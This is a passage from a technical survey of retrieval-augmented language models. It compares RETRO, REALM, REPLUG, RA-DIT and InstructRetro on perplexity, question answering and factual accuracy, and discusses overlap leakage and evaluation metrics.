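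The test does count against a stronger kind of generalisation, in which retrieved text helps a model predict words that the text doesn't contain. For example, a passage about a drought might make "famine" more likely. If RETRO did this often, group 0 should have improved, but on average it got slightly worse. The average includes the first chunk of every sequence, which has no neighbours and so can't gain or lose, but leaving those tokens out wouldn't turn the loss into a gain.

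### Searching by words instead of meaning

If the gain comes from shared words, a search that looks for shared words should increase it. The same group tried this in *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*. They kept the trained RETRO model as it was and changed only how it found its neighbours at test time:

| Search method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 14.00 |
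| Embeddings | 10.87 |
| Embeddings, then the top 1,000 re-sorted by BM25 | 10.46 |
| BM25 over the whole datastore | 8.95 |

Retrieving with BM25, a word-matching formula, lowered perplexity by more than 1.5 times as much as retrieving with embeddings. Re-ranking the embedding search's results with BM25 achieved only about a fifth of the extra reduction, because most of the best word matches were missing from those results. Only 22% of BM25's top four neighbours appeared in the embedding search's top 1,000.

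Because every row used the same model and corpus, this is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that shared words drive the gain. But some of the extra gain may come from leakage. During validation, the search covered both the training and validation sets, except for the document being tested. Norlund and colleagues had found that long duplicates were common in this data, and a search for matching words is very good at finding them.

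### Tests that take the overlap away

Retro-li comes close to testing retrieval without copies, because its datastores have almost no token overlap with the test text. Rashiti and colleagues tested swapped-in datastores on seven kinds of text, including the BBC articles. Five of the others follow, and the control is again the retrieval model without neighbours.

| Test text | Plain model | Control, no neighbours | With neighbours |
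|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 168.9 | 155.1 | 153.2 |
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 171.6 | 168.8 | 166.3 |
| Legal contracts | 330.0 | 318.4 | 314.3 |
| OpenWebText (web pages) | 312.2 | 301.9 | 297.1 |
| SlimPajama (mostly web pages) | 489.5 | 481.1 | 472.9 |

Rashiti and colleagues credit retrieval with the improvement, but on most of these more than half of it also appears in the control. Compared with the control, the neighbours lowered perplexity by 0.7% to 1.7% across all seven, a real but very small gain. This fits the view that retrieval helps mostly by supplying the words themselves, though the gain may also be small because datastores of under 3 billion tokens contain little relevant text.

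Newer experiments control overlap in other ways. Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann capped it only during training. At test time, every model received neighbours with no cap on overlap, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model that has learned to use retrieved text would predict text that doesn't overlap with its neighbours.

Singh and colleagues compared datastores built from documents the model had never trained on with datastores built from its own training data. Retrieving from the training data gave 72% to 92% of the perplexity reduction that unseen documents gave, so most of the benefit came from showing the model text again rather than giving it new information. They measured the perplexity of correct answers to benchmark questions, so these percentages may not carry over to running text like WikiText-103.

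The test closest to ordinary use measures accuracy. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) built a datastore of 380 billion words and deleted every paragraph that was more than 70% similar to a test question, again counting runs of 13. Using the rest, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised its score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, from 39.8% to 53.1%. The filter removes paragraphs that repeat a question but leaves in those that state the answer in other words. The result therefore shows that retrieval can help without leaked questions, but not that it can help without copying facts.

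None of these experiments repeats Norlund and colleagues' token-by-token count with a datastore of a trillion tokens, which is where RETRO's largest gains are.

### When copying is a fault

Copying facts is the intended behaviour of a system designed to move them out of the weights and into a corpus, just as a person might look up the dates of an event and write them down. The surface-based retrieval experiments support this view, and suggest that word matching works better than embeddings when the datastore serves as an external memory.

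Copying distorts the measurement when the datastore contains the test document itself. A new article won't already be online, so RETRO's perplexity of 3.92 is almost no evidence of how well it would help someone write one. Retrieval would still gain from names, dates and stock phrases in other documents.

Copying can also cause errors when the retrieved passage is about something else. For the *Great Circle* article, RETRO retrieved a passage about another novel, which had a "Rave" rating based on 38 reviews and had debuted at number one on the *New York Times* best-seller list. *Great Circle* had 22 reviews and debuted at number fourteen. The two passages use nearly the same sentences, so a model that copied the wording would get almost everything right except the numbers. Perplexity penalises those errors, but they affect only a handful of tokens, so the average can still improve if the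 model gets the rest of the paragraph right.

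## Effects on factual accuracy

Getting a name or number wrong barely changes a model's perplexity, so researchers have to score facts separately to measure whether retrieval makes the model more accurate.

### How researchers score facts

Most of the early evidence comes from open-domain question answering, in which a system must answer a question without being given a document that contains the answer. The usual metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct if it matches an entry on a list of acceptable answers, ignoring case, articles, punctuation and extra spaces. The open-domain version of Natural Questions has 3,610 test questions, all with answers of at most five tokens.

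Exact-match scoring rejects many good answers. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, checked 150 answers that had been marked wrong and found that only 62% really were. In 20 cases the wording differed from the answer list, such as "Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew" instead of "Kate Mulgrew". In another 20 the list was incomplete. For example, it gave "Florida" as the place where the US launches space shuttles, so a launch pad at the Kennedy Space Center was marked wrong. The other 17 questions had no fixed answer unless a date or a particular article was specified. Correcting for these problems raised the model's score from the mid-thirties to 57.8.

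Exact-match scoring somewhat favours retrieval over closed-book models. A closed-book model answers from its weights in its own words, whereas a system that copies its answer from a Wikipedia passage is more likely to match the reference wording, because the annotators who supplied the reference answers also worked from Wikipedia.

Scoring only the final answer ignores where it came from. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* gives the example of a question about the number of districts in Alabama. The answer is seven, so a system that took the word from a passage about "seven states" that tax food would get full marks.

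Some of the answers listed as correct are doubtful. For a question about the hotel in the film *The Shining*, the only listed answer is the Stanley Hotel. But according to the Wikipedia passages that Wang and colleagues retrieved for this question, the film's exterior shots show Timberline Lodge in Oregon, and the Stanley Hotel appears in a 1997 television version. A system that answered "Timberline Lodge" based on those passages would be marked wrong.

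For longer text, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, had models continue a set of true and false opening sentences, then compared the results with Wikipedia. They used two automatic measures:

entity error = named entities that don't appear in the matching Wikipedia article ÷ all named entities in the text

entailment ratio = continuations that the selected Wikipedia sentences support ÷ all continuations

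A tagging program finds named entities, such as names and dates. For the entailment ratio, the program selects two sentences from the article, and a separate neural network predicts whether they support the continuation.

If a model writes that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, the entity error is zero because both names occur in his Wikipedia article. The entailment ratio should detect this mistake, but it also counts a true statement as a failure if neither of the two selected sentences supports it. Lee and colleagues compared both measures with human judgements of 200 continuations. When one of them checked every claim against Wikipedia, the judgements correlated well with the measures (0.81 for entailment and −0.77 for entity error). The correlations fell to 0.47 and −0.46 when they instead used a majority vote of that researcher and two paid annotators.

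*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests for a different kind of error, using 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. People answered 94% of them truthfully, and the best model tested answered 58% truthfully. In the multiple-choice version, the MC1 score is the share of questions on which the model gives the single true answer a higher probability than any false one. MC2 allows several true answers and measures how much of the model's probability falls on them. Neither score shows whether the model would have produced a true answer without being given the options, and the test has little to do with obscure facts.

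### Question answering

The main scores on Natural Questions come from these systems:

| System | Year | Parameters | Text available when answering | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORQA | 2019 | 330 million | 13 million Wikipedia passages | 33.3 |
| T5-11B | 2020 | 11 billion | None | 34.5 |
| REALM | 2020 | 330 million | 13 million Wikipedia passages | 40.4 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 2020 | 770 million | Wikipedia, 100 passages per question | 51.4 |
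| DeepMind's plain model | 2021 | 7 billion | None | 30.4 |
| RETRO | 2021 | 7.5 billion | Wikipedia, 20 passages per question | 45.5 |

Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a Google model that turns one text into another, to answer questions closed-book. REALM scored about six points higher with 3% as many parameters. The exact gap is uncertain because reported T5 scores differ. Guu and colleagues quote 34.5 in the REALM paper, while Roberts and colleagues report 32.6, or 34.8 after extra training on masked names and dates, and other researchers quote 36.6. REALM is ahead in every case, though the bias in exact match probably accounts for part of its lead.

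For RETRO's score, Borgeaud and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on questions that each came with 20 Wikipedia passages found by DPR, instead of using their trillion-token datastore. The 15-point gain over the closed-book model shows that RETRO's cross-attention can learn to extract answers from good passages, but it doesn't show that a frozen BERT search through web text would find those passages.

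Fusion-in-Decoder beat RETRO by six points with a tenth of the parameters. *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) describes the model, which is built on T5. Like EMDR², it encodes passages separately and reads them together, but it takes 100 at a time. Increasing the number of passages from 10 to 100 added 3.5 points for a smaller version, whereas RETRO gained nothing beyond 20. Borgeaud and colleagues suspect that T5's design and training make Fusion-in-Decoder rely more on the encoded passages than RETRO does. NVIDIA's results are consistent with this. Its RETRO scored 40.9, while RETRO++, a variant that puts the best passage directly into the decoder's input, scored 54.1.

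Izacard and Grave also compared retrieval with storing knowledge in a model's weights. Their 770-million-parameter model, with BM25 as the retriever, scored 44.1, while the closed-book T5 with 11 billion parameters scored 36.6. They estimate that the two systems need about the same amount of memory once the text of Wikipedia is included, so by this measure plain text stored facts at least as well as the weights did.

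All these systems are small or old by the standards of 2026, so the differences between the scores are more informative than their level.

### Free text

Short questions are a favourable case for retrieval when the right passage is at hand. Wang and colleagues tested a harder case, using the prompts and measures of Lee and colleagues. They compared a RETRO model (1.5 billion parameters) with its plain GPT counterpart (1.3 billion), each with two ways of choosing the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Nucleus sampling draws at random from the most probable tokens, here those that together make up 90% of the probability.

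| Decoding | Opening sentence | Entity error, GPT → RETRO | Entailment ratio, GPT → RETRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | True | 39.87% → 37.42% | 12.91% → 16.66% |
| Greedy | False | 45.02% → 42.45% | 8.75% → 10.88% |
| Sampling | True | 52.42% → 52.14% | 2.93% → 3.11% |
| Sampling | False | 56.82% → 56.75% | 2.04% → 2.06% |

Retrieval improved factual accuracy under greedy decoding but had almost no effect under sampling. Even the greedy gain was modest, given that Wang and colleagues had replaced RETRO's datastore with Wikipedia for this test. RETRO could search the same encyclopedia that the scoring program used, yet more than a third of the named entities in its output didn't appear in the right article.

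A larger model without retrieval did much better. Lee and colleagues had tested GPT models from the same family, and their 8.3-billion-parameter model had an entity error of 28.06% and an entailment ratio of 22.80% under greedy decoding. NVIDIA's smaller RETRO models had about the same perplexity as GPT models with three times as many parameters. If retrieval had also improved factual accuracy as much as tripling the parameters, entity error would have fallen by about 7 points, based on interpolation between the 1.3- and 8.3-billion-parameter models, but it fell by 2.5 points.

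Greedy decoding makes both models look more accurate, but it also makes them repeat themselves, and a model that repeats the same sentence makes fewer new claims that could be wrong. Lee and colleagues found that a third of the 1.3-billion-parameter model's greedy continuations ended in repetition.

One possible reason sampling wipes out the gain is that retrieval often shifts probabilities only a little. For example, if the true name has a probability of 0.30 and a false one 0.35, retrieval might change these to 0.38 and 0.30. Greedy decoding would then switch from the false name to the true one, but sampling would choose the true name only slightly more often than before. After a wrong choice, the next search would start from text that contains the error.

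Lee and colleagues attribute factual errors to sampling that is equally random at every step, even where only one name would be correct. They adjusted the randomness as the text went on and trained the model further on Wikipedia. Together, these changes cut a 530-billion-parameter model's entity error under sampling from 33.3% to 14.5% without retrieval. Most of that model's room for improvement evidently lay in how it sampled words and what it had trained on, though a 1.5-billion-parameter model may not improve as much.

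The gain on TruthfulQA was smaller still. When the models saw only the question, MC1 rose from 23.4% to 24.8%, which is about 11 questions out of 817, and MC2 rose from 43.5% to 43.9%. When the prompt began with a few sample questions and answers, MC1 rose from 22.2% to 23.9%. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

### Why perplexity can fall much further than errors do

Most tokens in a factual sentence don't carry the fact. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023) introduces FACTOR, a test designed around this problem. The model is given the beginning of a document and four versions of the next sentence, one true and three with small errors. It passes if it assigns the true version the highest average log-probability per token. In one example, a judge "became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985", and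 a false version changes the year to 1987.

Suppose a biographical sentence has 20 tokens, one of which is a year, and a plain model loses 3 bits on each token, for a perplexity of 8. Retrieving similar biographies reduces the loss by 0.3 bits on every token except the year. The average loss falls to 2.715 bits and the perplexity to about 6.6, an 18% improvement, which is close to what NVIDIA's 1.5-billion-parameter RETRO achieved on held-out text. But if a false version of the sentence differs from the true one only in the year, the model is no better at telling them apart than it was without retrieval.

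Muhlgay and colleagues found that perplexity and factual accuracy can rank models differently. OPT-66B, a Meta model with 66 billion parameters, had worse perplexity on Wikipedia than GPT-J, which has 6 billion, but it picked the true sentence more often, and human annotators found the text it generated more factual. The two measures tend to move together across models, so perplexity gives some indication of accuracy, but it is a poor way to choose between two systems.

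Muhlgay and colleagues searched Wikipedia with BM25 every eight tokens and put the result in front of the text, which consistently raised models' scores on FACTOR. They had removed the test documents from the corpus, so the models could not look up the true sentence.

Misconceptions are a separate problem, because predicting web text well includes predicting its mistakes. If many pages repeat a health myth, a model that assigns the myth a higher probability has a lower perplexity on those pages. Lin and colleagues found that the largest models were generally the least truthful on TruthfulQA, as they would expect if models learn false answers from their training text. Retrieval from the same web pages can return the myth as easily as the correction. Wang and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA contains questions that no passage could help with, such as "Are all dogs dogs?" and "Are you conscious?".

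### Rare and popular entities

Retrieval ought to help most with facts too obscure for a model to have memorised, and the evidence supports this. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) wrote 14,000 questions from entries in the database Wikidata, such as "Who was the director of…?" and "In what city was… born?". They measured the popularity of each question's subject by its monthly Wikipedia page views, and counted an answer as correct if it contained an acceptable answer anywhere, which is a looser standard than exact match.

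GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, answered 35% of the questions correctly without retrieval. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, it got only 19% right, and an open model with 20 billion parameters got 16%. Increasing model size mostly improved accuracy on popular subjects. An open model with 2.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on those 4,000 questions when given one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph per question.

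On questions about popular entities, GPT-3 alone was at least as accurate as GPT-3 with retrieval. It had already memorised many of the answers, so a retrieved paragraph could add little and sometimes caused errors.

These models date from 2022 or earlier. The larger models released since then probably store more of the popular and moderately popular facts, so retrieval would add less for those. But Li found that newer models store no more facts than older models of the same size, which suggests that the basic pattern persists. A small model from 2026 should therefore still need retrieval to name an obscure film's director.

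The type of question affects which retriever works best. According to *Latent Retrieval*, a trained retriever beat BM25 by 6 to 19 points on questions from people who didn't know the answer. On trivia questions, whose writers knew the answer, BM25 did slightly better, because those writers tend to include telling words that a keyword search can match.

### What a bad passage does

Retrieval can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In the ORQA experiments, a BM25-based system was asked how many senators each US state has. It found a passage about Georgia's own legislature and answered 56. Wang and colleagues describe a similar error on the question of who invented the first home video security system. The top passage described Sanders Associates, the company behind the first home video game console, and a GPT model given only that passage answered "sanders associates". The third passage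 contained the correct inventor, Marie Van Brittan Brown.

Mallen and colleagues counted how often this happens. For GPT-3 with one retrieved paragraph, retrieval corrected 17% of all answers and spoiled 10%, a net gain of 7 points. The paragraph contained the correct answer in 88% of the cases that retrieval fixed and in only 14% of those it spoiled. Combining these figures with those for the questions where retrieval changed nothing gives GPT-3's approximate accuracy with good and bad paragraphs:

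| | Paragraph contains the answer (42% of questions) | Paragraph doesn't contain it (58%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 alone | 51% | 22% |
| GPT-3 with the paragraph | 84% | 10% |

A bad retrieved paragraph halves the model's accuracy, a loss of 11 points, but a good one adds about 33 points, so retrieval still improves accuracy overall. At those rates, it helps as long as the search finds the answer more than about a quarter of the time. The threshold will be higher for popular subjects, where the model already answers more questions correctly, so a bad paragraph can do more harm and there is less room for improvement.

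Retrieval reduced accuracy most on HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most plausible of four endings to a short description and does not involve looking up answers. Wang and colleagues placed the best neighbour from RETRO's search before each item's text and gave both to a plain GPT model. The largest model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 24.1%, and the smaller ones scored between 24% and 25%, about what guessing would give. RETRO, which processes its neighbours through cross-attention, scored 70.6% at the largest size.

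Wang and colleagues think that a model not trained on retrieved text pays too much attention to noisy passages. That may be right, but distraction alone doesn't seem to explain a fall to chance at every size. An unrelated fragment of web text at the start of the input may have broken the format the model relied on. Retrieved paragraphs helped GPT-3 in experiments by Mallen and colleagues, so a passage in the input isn't harmful in itself.

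Results depend on the contents of the datastore as well as on the search. In another test by Wang and colleagues, each model wrote 25 continuations per prompt. GPT produced at least one toxic continuation for 37% of prompts. RETRO did so for 40% when it searched its own training text and 35% when it searched Wikipedia.

Recent results are more encouraging on average. In 2025, Lyu and colleagues measured a 13-point gain from retrieval on MMLU-Pro, so the retrieved passages helped more often than they hurt. But an average gain doesn't show how many correct answers retrieval made wrong.

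One remedy is to retrieve only when the model is likely to need a passage. Mallen and colleagues set a popularity threshold for each type of question and used retrieval only below it. With BM25 as the retriever, GPT-3 retrieved passages for only 40% of the questions. The best version had the model write its own background passage for popular subjects and reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained much less from the threshold because they needed a passage for nearly every question.

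## Pretraining with retrieval or adding retrieval afterwards

GPT-3 was not trained with retrieved text, but Mallen and colleagues found that it answered far more questions correctly when a good Wikipedia paragraph came before the question. REALM and RETRO learned to use passages during pretraining, which requires a search for every piece of training text and, in RETRO's case, extra layers. The additional work is worthwhile only if the resulting model uses passages better than an ordinary model with passages in its prompt.

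### An unchanged model with passages in its prompt

Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, took finished models, left every weight alone and put one retrieved passage in front of the text. The model then predicts

p(next token | passage, text so far)

instead of p(next token | text so far). BM25 searches with the last 32 tokens, and a new passage replaces the old one every four tokens. RETRO uses the same number, 64, for the length of the query and the interval between searches. Ram and colleagues found that tying the two together makes predictions worse. BM25 also beat three embedding retrievers, including the averaged BERT vectors that RETRO uses.

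On WikiText-103, with the test articles removed from the Wikipedia datastore, perplexity per word (not per token, as in earlier figures) changed as follows:

| Model | Alone | With one passage | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 37.5 | 29.6 | 21% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 16.6 | 17% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 9.9 | 8.8 | 11% |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 8.5 | 7.6 | 11% |
| LLaMA, 33 billion | 6.3 | 6.1 | 3% |

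Ram and colleagues report that adding retrieval typically helps about as much as making the model two to three times larger. The gain nearly disappears for the largest LLaMA, a Meta model whose training data included Wikipedia, perhaps because it had already memorised much of what the passages contain. They also found that a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model with retrieval matched the 66-billion-parameter OPT model without it. The larger model is a weak baseline, though, because it had poor perplexity on Wikipedia in tests by Muhlgay and colleagues.

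One passage is not much to read, and the models of the time accepted only short inputs. Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *REPLUG*, got around this by running the model once per passage and averaging the results:

p(y | x) = sum over passages d of λ(d, x) × p(y | d, x)

REPLUG averages the language model's predictions across the retrieved passages, with weights λ from a softmax over the passages' similarity scores. RAG-Token averages in the same way, but Lewis and colleagues trained its reader, while REPLUG treats the language model as a black box that returns probabilities.

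Shi and colleagues trained the retriever. For each of 800,000 pieces of text, they used a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model to measure how probable the true continuation became with each of 20 candidate passages. They then trained the retriever to give higher probability to the more helpful passages, much as Atlas's perplexity distillation does. On the Pile, passages from the untrained retriever lowered bits per byte by an average of 4.7% across eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, and passages from the trained one by 7.7%. For the largest GPT-3, bits per byte fell from 0.80 without retrieval to 0.77 with the untrained retriever and 0.75 with the trained one. Averaging over random passages made predictions worse, so the gain doesn't come from averaging alone.

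REPLUG searched 47 billion tokens. RETRO's largest model gained about 3% on C4 by retrieving from 90 billion tokens. The comparison is rough because the test texts differ, but RETRO's special layers have no obvious advantage at this scale.

### Fine-tuning an ordinary model to read passages

Fine-tuning is a compromise between leaving the model unchanged and pretraining it with retrieval. *RA-DIT* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used instruction tuning, which trains a model on sample instructions and good responses, and put a retrieved passage in front of most of the instructions. If an instruction had several retrieved passages, each became a separate training example with the same correct answer. Some of the passages were irrelevant, so the model had to learn to ignore them and answer from its weights. A separate step, as in REPLUG, trained the retriever to favor passages that made the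 language model more likely to produce the correct answer. This step updated only the question encoder because updating the passage encoder too made results worse.

The base model was LLaMA with 65 billion parameters, and the datastore held 399 million chunks of Wikipedia and web text. These are exact-match scores on Natural Questions:

| System | No examples in the prompt | Five examples in the prompt |
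|---|---|---|
| LLaMA alone | 5.2 | 31.6 |
| LLaMA with passages, as in REPLUG | 28.8 | 42.3 |
| RA-DIT | 35.2 | 43.9 |

Adding five sample questions and answers to the prompt raised the plain model's score from 5.2 to 31.6 without any retrieval. The original score was evidently low mostly because the model knew many of the answers but didn't give them in the short form required for an exact match. Fine-tuning also teaches this format, which probably explains why RA-DIT's lead over the REPLUG arrangement shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.6 when the prompt contains examples.

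A control experiment by Lin and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They also instruction-tuned LLaMA on the same tasks without adding retrieved passages. Over six development tasks, with ten passages per question and no examples, the untuned model averaged 44.3, the one tuned without passages 47.8 and the one tuned with passages 51.0. With five examples, the untuned model averaged 56.6, slightly above the one tuned without passages (55.6) and the one tuned with them (55.8).

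RA-DIT also beat Atlas, which had been pretrained with retrieval. After both were fine-tuned on 64 examples per task, RA-DIT averaged 60.9 on eight tasks and Atlas averaged 56.8. Lin and colleagues conclude that a fine-tuned ordinary model can compete with one extensively pretrained with retrieval. But RA-DIT's reader had six times as many parameters as Atlas's, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

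### RETRO++ and a GPT that reads one passage

NVIDIA's experiments come closer to isolating the effect of pretraining with retrieval, because the RETRO and GPT models had the same decoder and were trained on the same text for the same number of steps. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the models to answer questions using passages that DPR had found, and varied where they fed in the passages.

| System | Where the passages go | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
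|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, closed-book | Nowhere | 36.1 | 45.1 |
| GPT with retrieval | The top one in the prompt | 50.9 | 60.9 |
| RETRO | All in the encoder | 40.9 | 59.9 |
| RETRO++ | The top one in the prompt, the rest in the encoder | 54.1 | 66.7 |

On Natural Questions, moving the best passage from RETRO's encoder to the decoder's input added 13.2 points. An ordinary GPT with one passage in its prompt beat RETRO by 10 points. RETRO had learned to use its encoder to predict running text from loosely similar neighbours, which is quite a different task from finding a short answer in a passage.

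RETRO++ beat the GPT with retrieval by 3.2 points on Natural Questions and 5.8 on TriviaQA. Wang and colleagues attribute this to pretraining with retrieval, but some of the gain may come from the extra passages RETRO++ was given. The GPT was given only the first passage, and in the two examples that Wang and colleagues print, the listed answer was in the third passage and the fifth. They did not include the natural control, a GPT with five passages in its prompt.

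Without fine-tuning on the questions, the gap was smaller. The 9.5-billion-parameter RETRO++ scored 25.9 and the GPT 24.4. After instruction tuning, they scored 31.2 and 29.8. On nine other language tasks, RETRO's average accuracy was 0.4 to 0.7 points higher than GPT's at every size. Pretraining with retrieval took 12% to 26% more GPU hours at the three sizes for which Wang and colleagues give figures. That is a lot of extra compute for half a point of accuracy, though RETRO's perplexity was also much lower.

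### InstructRetro

The same group then found a method that needs less compute. Its InstructRetro model began as a GPT with 43 billion parameters, pretrained on 1.1 trillion tokens without retrieval. Wang and colleagues added RETRO's encoder and cross-attention, bringing it to 48 billion parameters, and trained the whole model on another 100 billion tokens while retrieving from a corpus of 1.2 trillion. As a control, they trained the original GPT on the same 100 billion tokens without retrieval.

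Retrieval made this last stage 31% more expensive, but it was a small part of the whole:

(1.1 trillion × 1 + 0.1 trillion × 1.31) ÷ 1.2 trillion = 1.0258

The extra compute was 2.58% of the GPU hours. Embedding the datastore brings the total to roughly 3.1%, which is still small.

Models trained with this recipe had about the same perplexity as plain GPTs four times their size. The largest GPT in the comparison had 43 billion parameters, so the fourfold figure must come from the smaller models. The gap between the two kinds of model didn't narrow from 8 to 48 billion parameters.

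Wang and colleagues then instruction-tuned both models and tested them with the same passages in the prompt, either the top five from a good retriever or the task's own document if it had one. This removes the flaw in the RETRO++ comparison. InstructRetro outperformed its GPT counterpart by an average of 7% on eight short-answer tasks, 10% on four tasks with longer answers and 16% on three summarisation tasks.

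The percentages are relative, and the gains varied widely between datasets. In summarisation, scores rose by 39% on a dataset of government reports but by only 5% and 4% on the other two. The two short-answer tasks that depended on a search gained least, with Natural Questions rising from 37.0 to 38.9 and TriviaQA from 78.1 to 78.3. The six that supplied a document gained about 8% on average. InstructRetro seems to have become better at reading what it is given, whether or not a search supplied it.

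InstructRetro and RA-DIT appeared within days of each other, and each paper reports that its own system compares well with the other. InstructRetro scores higher than RA-DIT on Natural Questions (38.9 against 35.2) and TriviaQA (78.3 against 75.4) with a smaller model, based on RA-DIT scores that both papers report. The base models, tuning data and prompts all differ, so these scores don't show which method is better.

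### Removing the encoder

All the InstructRetro scores above come from a model without its retrieval encoder. Wang and colleagues switched off the cross-attention, leaving an ordinary 43-billion-parameter decoder, and compared it with the full 48-billion-parameter model. On short answers, the decoder alone was 7% better than the GPT and the full model was 6% better. On longer answers, both were 10% better.

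This suggests that most of the benefit on these tasks comes from changes to the decoder's weights during training with retrieved text. Once trained, the decoder no longer needs the special layers. Wang and colleagues think pretraining with retrieval made the decoder better at using information in its context.

However, the experiment gave the encoder little chance to help. Instruction tuning ran with the encoder off, because a search of the pretraining corpus tends to return poor neighbours for instructions. At test time the encoder received only two neighbours, and the prompt already contained five passages or the whole document. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the encoder is useless when it is the only route for retrieved text, as it is in RETRO's perplexity results.

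It is also unclear why the decoder improved. During the extra pretraining, retrieved text reached it only through cross-attention, never as part of its input, yet it became better at reading its input. The improvement probably isn't in general predictive skill, because DeepMind's RETRO models with retrieval switched off were no better than plain models at predicting web text.

Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Pretraining*, found that an ordinary decoder can make a similar gain without any retrieval layers. Pretraining normally fills each training sequence with unrelated documents. The researchers instead used a retriever to link each document to similar ones, then ordered the documents by following the links, visiting each document once, so that neighbouring documents landed in the same 8,192-token sequence. For example, a report on World Cup prize money might follow one about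 earlier prizes, which makes a phrase such as "the highest so far" easier to predict.

"In-Context Pretraining" trained two models on the same 306 billion tokens, one with related documents placed next to each other and one with documents in random order. Without retrieved passages, both scored 17.0 on Natural Questions. With retrieved passages in the prompt, the model trained on the reordered documents scored 32.2 and the other 28.5. Reordering improved the model's use of retrieved passages but not its recall of facts. Finding the related documents took about 190 GPU hours, compared with nearly 28,000 to train the 7-billion-parameter model.

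A third model was trained on each document together with its nearest neighbours, which puts retrieved text directly in the decoder's input. It scored only 20.1 with passages. Shi and colleagues attribute this to repetition, since popular documents appear repeatedly as neighbours and the model trains on less varied text in the same number of steps. RETRO may avoid the problem because it takes its neighbours as input without having to predict them.

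The InstructRetro experiments don't include a decoder that continued training on reordered documents, so we can't tell how much of InstructRetro's improvement required searching a trillion tokens.

### Why passages usually go in the prompt

By 2024, the standard method was to put retrieved text in the prompt. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach "currently dominant". It works with any language model and any retriever, and a developer can replace either without changing the other. It also works through an API, which matters because the companies that sell access to the strongest models rarely expose their internals. Ram and colleagues say that the need for new layers and further training limited RETRO's adoption despite its results.

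A large datastore does not need a special architecture. Shao and colleagues built one of 1.4 trillion tokens and put the top three retrieved passages in the prompts of ordinary models. Perplexity kept falling as the datastore grew, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with the full datastore had lower perplexity than the 13-billion-parameter version without it. For open-domain questions, NVIDIA searched Wikipedia or other small collections, as DeepMind had, and its best systems also put the retrieved passages in the prompt.

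Putting retrieved passages in the prompt adds computation. Each passage goes through every layer of the main network, whereas RETRO's neighbours go through a small two-layer encoder. The computation for each position also depends on everything before it, so the model must process the whole text again whenever a new passage is added at the front. At Ram and colleagues' recommended setting, a 200-token answer needs 50 searches, which means processing as many as 51,200 positions with inputs of up to 1,024 tokens. Most systems avoid this by searching once, before the answer begins, although the passages may stop being relevant partway through.

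REPLUG averages the predictions from separate runs of the model, one for each retrieved passage. With ten passages of 128 tokens and a text of 128 tokens, the separate runs process 10 × 256 = 2,560 tokens, while a single prompt with all ten passages has 1,408. Attention compares pairs of tokens, so it does about a third as much work in the separate runs (10 × 256² against 1,408²). But the feed-forward blocks do almost twice as much, and the model must compute every new token of the answer ten times. The separate runs also prevent the model from combining facts from two passages within one prediction.

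A poor passage in the prompt can also mislead a model, as it did GPT on HellaSwag. RA-DIT addresses this by training on irrelevant passages, and Lin and colleagues report that their tuned model tends to reply "I don't know" when the retriever returns an incorrect passage.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Wang and colleagues described the 48-billion-parameter model of 2023 as the largest yet pretrained with retrieval, and it may still be the largest. In April 2026, Singh and colleagues illustrated the approach with REALM, RETRO and Atlas, the newest of which dates from 2022. Their list isn't exhaustive, and the companies behind the largest models publish little about their pretraining, so a larger undisclosed model could exist. Researchers are still working on the idea. QueryLM and Co-LMLM, both from 2026, learn to search during pretraining, but they insert what they find into the running text,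 much as retrieved passages are added to a prompt, instead of feeding it into special layers.

The biggest change since REPLUG is that the model now often decides when to search. In the systems of 2023, a program ran the search at fixed points, using the user's question or the latest tokens as the query. Many assistants now give the model search as a tool. The model writes a query, reads the results and may search again before it answers. Researchers call this arrangement agentic, and *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) surveys it. The retrieved passages are still placed in the model's prompt.

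Some of these systems also store what they learn from one conversation to the next, so the corpus they search is no longer fixed. *All-in-One Memory* (2026) notes that most of them still follow hand-written rules for what to store, update and look up, and contrasts them with RAG and REALM, which fetch evidence for one query at a time.

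## How much text to train on and how much to retrieve from

According to *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), developers are starting to run short of fresh text for training larger models, and now spend extra compute on repeating, paraphrasing or distilling the text they already have. The usual scaling studies assume that more fresh text is always available. Developers can also use their existing text for retrieval. A developer can train on a document, put it in the datastore, or do both, and the best choice depends on how much each use improves the model and how much compute it takes.

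### MassiveDS, from 14 billion tokens to 1.4 trillion

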